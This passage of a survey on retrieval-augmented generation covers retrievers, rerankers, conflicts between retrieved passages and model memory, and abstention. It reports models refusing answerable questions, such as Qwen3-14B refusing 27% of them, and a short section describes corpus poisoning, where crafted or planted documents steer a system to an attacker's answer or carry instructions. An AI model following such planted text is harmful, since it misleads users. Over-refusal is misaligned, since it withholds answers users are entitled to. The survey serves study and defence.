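For "Who likes quokkas?", the method finds the closest match to the vector for "quokkas" among the words of a profile, so the other 47 items don't dilute it. In S and colleagues' toy model, $G$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{D/\log\ell}$, so the length of the list has little effect on $G$. Unlike BM25, the method can also match a synonym, because it compares vectors rather than spellings.

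Fine-tuning widens GTE-ModernColBERT's advantage over Qwen3. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT reached 99.8% on held-out LIMIT questions, while the fine-tuned Qwen3 model reached 6.8%. S and colleagues found that fine-tuning on LIMIT lowered GTE-ModernColBERT's recall on MS MARCO by only one point.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons had left open whether a single vector would do as well as several if it contained as many numbers in total. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed questions and documents for which it wouldn't. Ranking every relevant document above every irrelevant one takes single vectors of exponential size, while multi-vector embeddings of polynomial size are enough. By the $2k+1$ result, such cases must have an enormous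 number of relevant documents per question, so they have little bearing on questions about single facts. On ANDOR, a benchmark based on this construction, fine-tuning barely helped the single-vector models and substantially improved the multi-vector ones.

The main drawback is storage. GTE-ModernColBERT uses 128 numbers per word fragment. If a 100-word passage has about 130 fragments, it needs some 16,600 numbers, nearly 22 times as many as in DPR. DPR's 65 GB index would grow to about 1.4 TB before compression, and each comparison would also take more computation. Engineers have reduced both storage and computation considerably, but they remain higher than for single vectors.

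Multi-vector models are not always better. Before fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT had 21% recall in Wikum and colleagues' test on finding duplicate questions, compared with 75% for DistilBERT. Matching individual words helps more when a question names a particular thing than when two people phrase the same request differently.

### Reranking

A reranker avoids the compression problem because it reads the question and the passage together. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from 2025, all 46 profiles from the small version of LIMIT and all 1,000 questions in one input. Gemini answered every question correctly, while the best single-vector model found only 54.3% of the relevant profiles in its top two results.

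Reranking is slow because scoring 100 passages of 100 words means running about 10,000 words through a large network for every question. A reranker is therefore used only on the candidates that a faster retriever has selected, and it can't recover what that retriever missed. On the full LIMIT dataset, a perfect reranker would find only 4.8% of the relevant profiles in Qwen3-Embedding's first 100 results. It could find 93.6% in BM25's first 100, provided that the question and the profiles use the same words.

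## How retrieved passages and model memory compete for the answer

The generator can take an answer from the retrieved passages or from its own memory, and the answer alone rarely shows which it used. A model that replies "Askvoll" may have copied the word from Furset's biography in its input, or it may have learned it from the same biography during training.

### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues made each passage's contribution explicit. Their system turns the dot products of the top k passages into weights that add up to 1:

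$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{E_Q(x)^\top E_P(z)}}{\sum_{z'\in\,\text{top-}k}e^{E_Q(x)^\top E_P(z')}}$$

The system then computes the weighted sum given in the background section, with the generator reading one passage at a time. Because the generator writes the answer $y$ as a series of word fragments $y_1, y_2,\dots$, its probability for the whole answer is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

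Suppose the retriever returns two passages for "Where was Arve Furset born?", one on Furset and one on Arve Moen Bergset, the folk singer from Sandnessjøen. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Passage | Dot product | Weight | Probability of "Askvoll" | Probability of "Sandnessjøen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furset's biography | 80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Bergset's biography | 79 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

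"Askvoll" gets 0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.60, and "Sandnessjøen" gets 0.73 × 0.01 + 0.27 × 0.70 = 0.20. If the two dot products are swapped, the totals become 0.25 and 0.51, and the system names the wrong town even though the generator's probabilities for each passage haven't changed. Bergset's biography doesn't mention Askvoll, so the 0.05 can only come from the model's memory of its training data, even if that memory is no more than a list of Norwegian place names.

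As in DPR's training loss, only the differences between the scores matter, so two useless passages with dot products of 20 and 19 would also get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Lewis and colleagues' second version mixes the passages anew for every word fragment, by putting the sum inside the product:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_i\sum_{z\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

Averaging over passages separately for each fragment of an answer helps when no single passage supports the whole answer. Suppose an answer has two fragments, and two retrieved passages have equal weight. One passage gives the first fragment a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. Calculating the whole answer's probability under each passage and then averaging gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Averaging each fragment's probability over the passages and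 then multiplying gives (0.45 + 0.05)² = 0.25.

The second version also switches between retrieved text and memory within a sentence. When writing a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one passage for the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises* and another for the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, it no longer relied on any one passage, because BART could finish the titles from memory.

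Training minimises $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the right answer, without needing labels for the right passage. A passage gains weight if it makes the right answer more probable than the other passages do. If the generator has memorised the answer so well that every passage gives it the same probability, the retriever learns nothing from that example. Lewis and colleagues updated the question encoder and the generator but left the passage index fixed.

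On Natural Questions, the retrieval system reached 44.5% exact match with a 400-million-parameter generator, while an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval reached 34.5%. People who compared 452 pairs of quiz clues judged the retrieval system more factual than BART in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%.

### Passages in the prompt

Most systems today put all the retrieved passages into one long input. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) already did this with a single retrieved paragraph, which it joined to the question. The generator does not receive the retriever's scores, which are reflected only in the order of the passages.

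The passages then affect the answer through attention. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. Before the model writes each token, a head assigns weights to all the earlier positions and carries over information from those with the highest weights. Between the attention steps, feed-forward networks process each position separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual memory.

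Reading all the passages together lets a model compare them and combine their facts, but it also removes the limit that the old formula put on each passage. In the example above, Bergset's biography could contribute at most 0.27 to any answer under that formula. In a shared prompt, its contribution has no fixed limit, and it can also change how the model reads Furset's biography.

### Copying and recalling inside the network

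A small group of attention heads does much of the copying from the prompt. Researchers call them retrieval heads, though they are unrelated to the retriever, and according to *DySCO* (2026) they usually make up less than 5% of all heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text, ask the model about it, and count how often a head's strongest attention falls on the word in that sentence that the model is writing. This test can miss heads that help with paraphrase or reasoning.

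To measure how much a model depends on such heads, *HeadMem* (2026) selects heads in a Llama model by a related test and switches them off. Without the top 64 of the model's 1,024 heads, the score on a lookup task with 32,000-token inputs fell from 82.5 to 7.1. Switching off 64 random heads also lowered the score, to a median of 48.2, but never by as much.

The selected heads match words in the text to words in the question and attend to what follows. They miss evidence that shares no words with the question, so the generator has some of BM25's weakness even after a dense retriever has found a relevant passage that is worded differently. Other heads may compensate for this. *AttnComp* (2025) reports that certain heads in the middle layers of three models attend more strongly to relevant evidence.

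*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests which layers of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, copy names from the prompt. In the experiment, only a short run of layers could attend to a name such as "Einstein". The model never produced the name when the run was in the first half of the network, but almost always did with runs of 12 layers in the second half.

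They then stopped the other words of the prompt from attending to the name, while the position where the model writes its answer still could. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell", so it had evidently extracted who the person was but not the exact word. The model needs prior knowledge of the person to do this, so it probably wouldn't work for Furset.

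*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some attention heads ("memory heads") promote the remembered answer and others ("context heads") promote the answer in the context, so removing one kind would settle a conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that these roles change with the input. Li, Chen and Tong ranked the context heads of a small model, Gemma-2b, on prompts with a single false sentence. When they replaced the sentence with a fluent false paragraph, two of the top four acted as memory heads.

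Combining too many helpful changes could also reduce their benefit. With false paragraphs in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Adjusting one head raised it to 0.12 and adjusting three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting ten raised it to only 0.14.

Attention heads that favour the remembered answer don't seem to detect falsehood. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments on two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The heads that helped keep the models from copying a false statement also suppressed the copying of true ones.

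In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) made three small models switch between copying an answer from the input and recalling one from memory. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states when a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and when it appeared in a sentence that addressed the question. Adding three times this difference to the internal states was enough to induce copying, and it worked at several places in the input. Restoring recall required subtracting 30 times the difference at the false answer itself, which made the models' text less fluent.

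Copying from the context is easier to induce than recall only in the sense that it takes a smaller push. With the larger push, Gemma2-2B returned to the remembered answer on up to 66% of PopQA questions, while the smaller push induced copying on only 34%. The prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there. All these studies used models with open weights, mostly small ones, and the mechanism may differ in the largest commercial models.

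### Agreement, conflict and silence

If memory and passage agree, the answer is probably right, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Training data usually include Wikipedia, so both may go back to the same article. If only the passage contains the fact, retrieval can supply what the model lacks. If only memory contains it, the passage can get in the way. (If neither does, the best reply is to abstain.)

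Mallen and colleagues measured how often retrieval helps and how often it hurts. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts about people and things, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. The table shows the results for the GPT-3 model davinci-003, with and without the top paragraph retrieved by Contriever.

| GPT-3 from memory | GPT-3 with the paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
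|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval gave GPT-3 a net gain of 7 points, but on one question in ten the model was right without retrieval and wrong with it. In most of those cases, the retrieved paragraph did not contain the answer.

Retrieval helped most with obscure entities. For the 4,000 least popular entities, GPT-3 answered 19% of the questions correctly from memory and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 16%, so larger models had learned little more about them. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with the Contriever retriever did better than GPT-3 without retrieval. For popular entities, GPT-3's memory was at least as good as retrieval.

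Mallen and colleagues therefore turned retrieval off for entities above a popularity threshold, which they chose separately for each type of question. The best version, which used retrieved text for some questions and text written by GPT-3 for others, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. The approach needs a popularity figure for every entity, and it can't detect when a fact about a famous person has changed.

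### Changing the answer in the passage

Researchers test whether a model relies on the retrieved passage or its memory by altering the passage so that the two conflict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaced each answer in the passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

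They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered cases where it gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share where it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

With 20% original answers, 50% substitutes and 30% others, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or 0.29, because the formula ignores the "other" answers. Those answers were common, and in a sample of 40 of them, some were variants of the original or substitute name, while 19 didn't appear in the passage.

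Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of different sizes on Natural Questions. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). But one of their T5 models had a ratio of 29.5% on training questions and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers didn't occur in the training set. Much of the "memory" in this experiment therefore came from training on the same questions.

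Models also ignored altered passages more often when a worse retriever had supplied their training passages, presumably because they had learned that passages seldom contain the answer. Training on altered passages made models ignore them less often, cutting the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised exact match on the unaltered new questions from 32.9% to 40.0%.

Providing several passages reduces a model's reliance on memory but doesn't eliminate it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios of 2% to 15% when the answer was replaced in every evidence document. When only some documents were altered, the models leaned towards the original answer.

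### Conflicts in newer models

Commercial models from 2025 and 2026 usually follow the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, placing one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each question. In a second test, the model answered first, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. A third test, on 100 questions, varied only the instruction. The last four columns give the share of cases in which the model adopted the false answer.

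| Model | Right from memory | False sentence, then question | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
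| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect. Given the same false sentence, GPT-5.5 repeated it every time under one instruction and 6% of the time under the other. The models evidently still had access to the remembered answer and used the instruction to choose between it and the retrieved text.

Once a model had stated an answer, it was more likely to switch to the passage's answer if the entity was less popular. Claude switched for 95.3% of the least popular entities and 71.7% of the most popular, and Llama for 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini's rate hardly varied with popularity. DeepSeek's low overall rate partly reflects hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in this test gave neither its original answer nor the passage's.

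The first column should be read with some caution, because a model with no correct memory has little basis for rejecting the false sentence. Wrong memories don't explain the whole result, though. In a variant where the prompt told the model what it had said before, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 98.2% of the cases it had got right unaided. A more serious limitation is that most retrieved context is unlike a single blunt sentence with no other passage to contradict it. The questions were also mainly about films, books and other creative works.

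Results are less uniform for smaller open models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, partly because small ones had no remembered answer to give. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, couldn't name the author of a single test book.

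Model size only partly determines whether a model answers from memory or from the context. Post-training lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 in the "Instruct" versions of Ministral. Rewording the question, for instance as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could shift the share by 80 points or more. When a fluent passage elaborated on the false claim in the context, all 31 models followed the context more, by a median of 19 points. The effect of popularity was clear in 17 models and absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

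A single rate of "trust in context" therefore describes a model poorly. To learn how a system handles conflicts, an engineer has to test it with its real prompt and passages.

How often a fact changes may matter more than how famous the entity is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises experiments in which changeable facts were the hardest to override, though they are the ones that retrieval most needs to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata entry, but those questions were mostly about facts that never change.

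### The order and number of passages

According to the well-known "lost in the middle" result, models use a passage best when it comes near the beginning or end of the input. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) repeats a version of that experiment on one model, with a small sample of 40 questions. Moving the right passage among 20 documents had a larger effect than changing the number of documents while keeping the right passage first.

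A problem's position in the input seems to matter mainly when the surrounding text contains other questions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests this with reasoning problems. When the filler text contained other questions and the input was 64,000 tokens long, accuracy was 22 to 94 points lower with the problem in the middle than at the end. With neutral filler at 8,000 tokens, position changed accuracy by at most 4 points. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the model's wrong replies matched the answer to one of the filler questions, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

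Reordering the passages in an ordinary RAG system does little to improve accuracy. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) finds no statistically significant difference in accuracy between a random order and more careful strategies. For more than 60% of the test questions, the retriever had returned passages that lowered accuracy, so moving the top-ranked passages to the favoured positions can put a harmful one there.

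Irrelevant passages do the most harm when they look relevant. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages left answer quality unchanged while distracting ones lowered it, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites a study in which some off-topic documents even helped. In *UNREAL* (2026), which always keeps the right passage in the input, distractors chosen by a retriever interfered more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number of distractors grew. A better retriever can increase this interference as well as reduce it, because the irrelevant passages it returns look more relevant.

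The strongest models are less sensitive to irrelevant text, at least on some tests. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) removed irrelevant text until a quarter of the input remained. This raised the score of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, from 0.196 to 0.279 on a test of facts scattered through long documents, while Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 were already at the ceiling. *GraphNIAH* (2026) hides parts of a network of connections in inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. Neither input length nor the type of distractor had a clear effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60% as the input grew, but the drop was not statistically significant. However, the task has no passages that assert a wrong answer, and RAG systems have to handle that kind of distractor.

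### False passages

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured what happens when retrieved passages are false. The system gave Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a laptop, three passages per question. These came from about 19,600 Wikipedia evidence sentences and ten fuller passages that Fasolino had added. Fasolino then used simple rules to alter some of the retrieved passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not".

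Many passages contained nothing that a rule could change, so Fasolino sorted the runs by the number of passages altered. The second column counts only questions the system had answered correctly from the unaltered passages.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | False detail repeated (all runs) | Model abstained (all runs) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 418 |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% | 511 |
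| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% | 289 |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% | 105 |

When three passages were altered, the model lost correct answers mostly by abstaining, and a smaller share of its replies repeated a false detail than when two were altered. In 57.6% of the replies that repeated a false detail, the model then said that the information was insufficient. It repeated 15.2% of swapped names and numbers but only 1.1% of inserted negations, although the scoring may have missed some repeated negations.

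Three controls of 147 runs each show how the passages affected accuracy. The model answered 77.6% correctly with unaltered passages and 83.7% correctly from memory, with no passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained every time.

This happened because the prompt instructed the model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The model gave that reply even when it had the answer in memory. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but abstained with them. The instruction also explains why this result seems to contradict studies in which random passages did no harm. An irrelevant passage does little harm alongside the right one, but without the right one, a model that may not use its memory has nothing to answer from.

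These figures aren't a reliable guide to other systems. Fasolino tested one 8-billion-parameter model on only 37 distinct questions, so the estimate of 72.0% has a 95% interval from 51.5% to 92.0%. The questions were about well-known subjects, where the model's memory is strong and retrieval has least to add. The no-passage test had to use a different instruction, so its 6-point lead isn't a strict comparison. Because the rules could alter more passages for some questions than for others, the rows of the table contain different mixes of questions, which may explain part of the rise.

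### Planted documents and defences

Fasolino altered passages after retrieval, whereas someone who plants a document in a corpus must get the retriever to return it and the generator to follow it. Fasolino cites work by Zou and colleagues showing that a small number of crafted passages can steer a RAG system to an answer the attacker chooses, and work by Carlini and colleagues showing that tampering with web-scale collections is practical. Instead of false facts, planted text can also contain instructions that the attacker hopes the model will carry out.

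Answers about obscure entities are probably the most vulnerable to false documents. A false document about Furset would compete with few genuine ones, and a model with little memory of him would have little information that contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata's results are consistent with this, since most of the models were more likely to abandon their own answers when the entity was unpopular.

The simplest defence against false passages is to tell the model to check them against its own knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's test, telling models to use their own knowledge and warning them that the document might contain errors cut the adoption of false answers from 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. However, the test didn't include attempts to get round the instruction. Relying on the model's own knowledge also loses the benefit of retrieval for anything the model doesn't know or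 has learned wrongly.

Another defence is to judge each document before answering. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) kept the questions and their evidence fixed and added two kinds of misleading passage. When the added passages came from other questions, assessment raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. Passages written to assert a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from the evidence, but assessment still improved the answers. Averaging three judgements of a document's quality did not reliably improve on using one.

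Developers who can change a model's internal computation can also use JuICE, a method from Li and colleagues. It runs the model twice and adds scaled copies of the outputs of selected attention heads from the first run to the second. It could restore the remembered answer in open models with up to 8 billion parameters, even when they were given a fluent false paragraph. Like the instruction, it only helps if the remembered answer is correct.

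Some measures that stop a model from ignoring a correct passage also make it more likely to repeat a false one. Longpre and colleagues' training on altered passages made models follow the context, which helps when a fact has changed and the passage is up to date. But the same training teaches a model to repeat whatever name the passage contains, so it would also make a planted document more effective. Abstaining is also not a reliable sign that passages have been altered. In Fasolino's experiment, the model abstained more often as more passages were altered, although it abstained most often when the passages were true but irrelevant.

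## Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

A retriever can return a passage about the right person that lacks the fact needed to answer the question. For example, a passage about Arve Furset's Eurovision songs is relevant to the question of where he was born but doesn't answer it.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give another example. The question asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. A text that places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, does answer the question. (It also repeats a popular myth, since the error code has nothing to do with a room.)

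### Sufficient, entailed and true

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named and defined this property. A question $Q$ with retrieved context $C$ has sufficient context if and only if some $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so the answer to a question about a birthplace has to be a place. The context must also allow a definite answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient.

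Sufficiency differs from entailment, which concerns one particular answer chosen in advance. The table compares them for the question about Furset's birthplace.

| Retrieved context | Relevant | Sufficient | Entails "Askvoll" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Furset was born in Askvoll." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Furset studied in Trondheim." | Yes | No | No |
| "Furset was born in Trondheim." (false) | Yes | Yes | No |

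A context that entails some answer to the question is sufficient, even if it doesn't entail the one in the benchmark's answer key. For example, the passage and the answer key may be about different people named Abe Lincoln.

As the last row shows, a context can count as sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a working system has to judge its passages without knowing the right answer.

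Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how models handle such contexts. For example, where a retrieved passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, Setiawan replaced her name with "Anne Archer" and put the altered passage in the prompt with four others that lacked the answer. Setiawan instructed three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when no passage contained an answer, but 41.6% when one passage supported a false answer. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted name.

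Setiawan counts all these answers as failures. But under Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered context is sufficient, so the instruction permitted an answer. The models would need information from outside the passages to detect the error. Setiawan tried making them abstain when their confident answers from memory disagreed with the passages. This cut the rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the models answered only 33.4% of the questions with good passages, down from 79.3%.

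### A missing link, two Mias and a Paris in Texas

Joren and colleagues illustrate the definition of sufficient context with cases where the context nearly answers the question. For the question of where Bob was born, a context that gives only his mother's birthplace, New York, is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if other passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The definition allows combining facts from several passages, but not assuming a connection that no passage states.

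For the question "What sport does Mia play?", the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because it answers the question whichever Mia the user meant. That seems right only if the reply covers both women. A system that replies "basketball" has guessed which Mia the user meant, and the label "sufficient" does not indicate this.

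The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient context for the question "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, since no train runs from Texas to France. Judging sufficiency therefore takes some background knowledge that isn't in the passages, in this case geography, and the definition doesn't specify how much. Many readers would accept "Ali lives in Paris" as sufficient for the answer "France".

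### What models did with insufficient context in 2024

Joren and colleagues used a language model to apply the definition to whole benchmarks. People first labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts, in which even an insufficient context often named the entity in the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs. A check for the exact words of the reference answer matched them on 81%. With only 115 pairs, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%.

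Insufficient context was common. In MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining two to four facts, the rater found the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions tested, even though the benchmark supplies its own passages.

The next table shows how four models answered the 115 human-labelled questions.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
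|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Better retrieval would prevent only some of these errors, since three of the four models gave wrong answers to more than 12% of the questions with sufficient context.

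Models abstained less often when they received retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, because a passage containing the answer can let a model reply correctly instead of abstaining. Gemma's results are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without context and 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient context, which may be harder, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of that context.

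Newer models don't necessarily behave this way. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to Minecraft after the date of the searchable corpus. On these 300 unanswerable questions, retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. The rate isn't directly comparable with Joren and colleagues' because it leaves out questions that the passages could answer. But the increase shows that relevant passages can help a model recognise that a fact is missing.

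One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the retrieved passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor wasn't a recognised item and would provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4. Thakur and colleagues don't count denying that an item exists as a correct abstention, because an item missing from old pages may exist by the time someone asks about it. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it correctly abstained.

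### Correct answers from insufficient context

On the benchmarks that the rater labelled, the strongest models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that had insufficient context. Joren and colleagues read examples to find out why.

Some questions are easy to guess, such as "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" In other cases, the passages contain only part of the answer, and the rest has to come from the model's memory. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*, and the context lists the actresses but not the role. The rater labelled some contexts insufficient only by mistake or because the answer needed a long chain of reasoning.

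Joren and colleagues believe that the models gave most of the correct answers from memory, though some correct answers remained after the team removed questions that a model could answer without passages. On the human-labelled questions, the models correctly answered only 10% to 23% of those with insufficient passages, so the 35% to 62% depends heavily on the kind of question.

### Selective answering

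A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. If $c$ is the confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of a wrong answer is

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1c+w_2s)}}$$

The weights come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. The system abstains when the probability is above a threshold, which its operator can set low for medical questions and higher where mistakes matter less.

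For open models, Joren and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and having the model judge five times whether an answer was correct. This would have been too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for their most likely answers with probabilities. A 24-billion-parameter rater called FLAMe labeled whether the context was sufficient. It reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any single chunk is, so it can miss an answer that depends on facts in two different chunks.

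Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. On HotpotQA, another benchmark of questions that often need several facts, adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than 5 points at a coverage of about 70%. Gemma gained more than 10 points when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On MuSiQue, where Gemma's overall accuracy was only 18.4%, the fitted weight for sufficiency was zero, so the label made no difference.

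A commercial Google product now checks whether the context is sufficient and searches again if it isn't, as Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*.

### Telling a model to abstain

A simpler remedy is to tell the generator to abstain when the passages lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested this instruction on 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, giving each model 300 questions with sufficient context and 300 with insufficient context. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases. The table shows seven of the models. An ideal model would answer 100% of the sufficient cases and 0% of the insufficient ones, a difference of 100 points.

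| Model | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 87.3% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 70.3% | 16.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 88.7% | 27.4 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 73.0% | 32.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 88.3% | 39.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 81.7% | 41.7 points |

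A low figure in the first column can mean that a model is reluctant to answer. Qwen3-14B answered fewer of the insufficient cases than Qwen3-32B, but it also refused 27% of the questions it could have answered. Judged by the difference, the larger Qwen3 models were better at telling the two kinds of case apart. The test included none of the leading commercial models.

These rates seem to contradict Setiawan's results, in which small models with a similar instruction answered at most 1% of questions whose answer was not in the passages. The tests differ in two ways that probably matter. Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, while many of Chen, Hua and Xiao's insufficient cases keep part of the evidence. Setiawan's models also had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", which made the decision explicit.

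An instruction to abstain can also work when the text answers only part of a question, if the gap is easy to see. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked questions in three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score it requires and whether a 70% average is enough. In most cases, the reference text covered only some of the parts. Without instructions to stay within the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. One added sentence, telling the model to answer only from the text and to say which parts it didn't cover, cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

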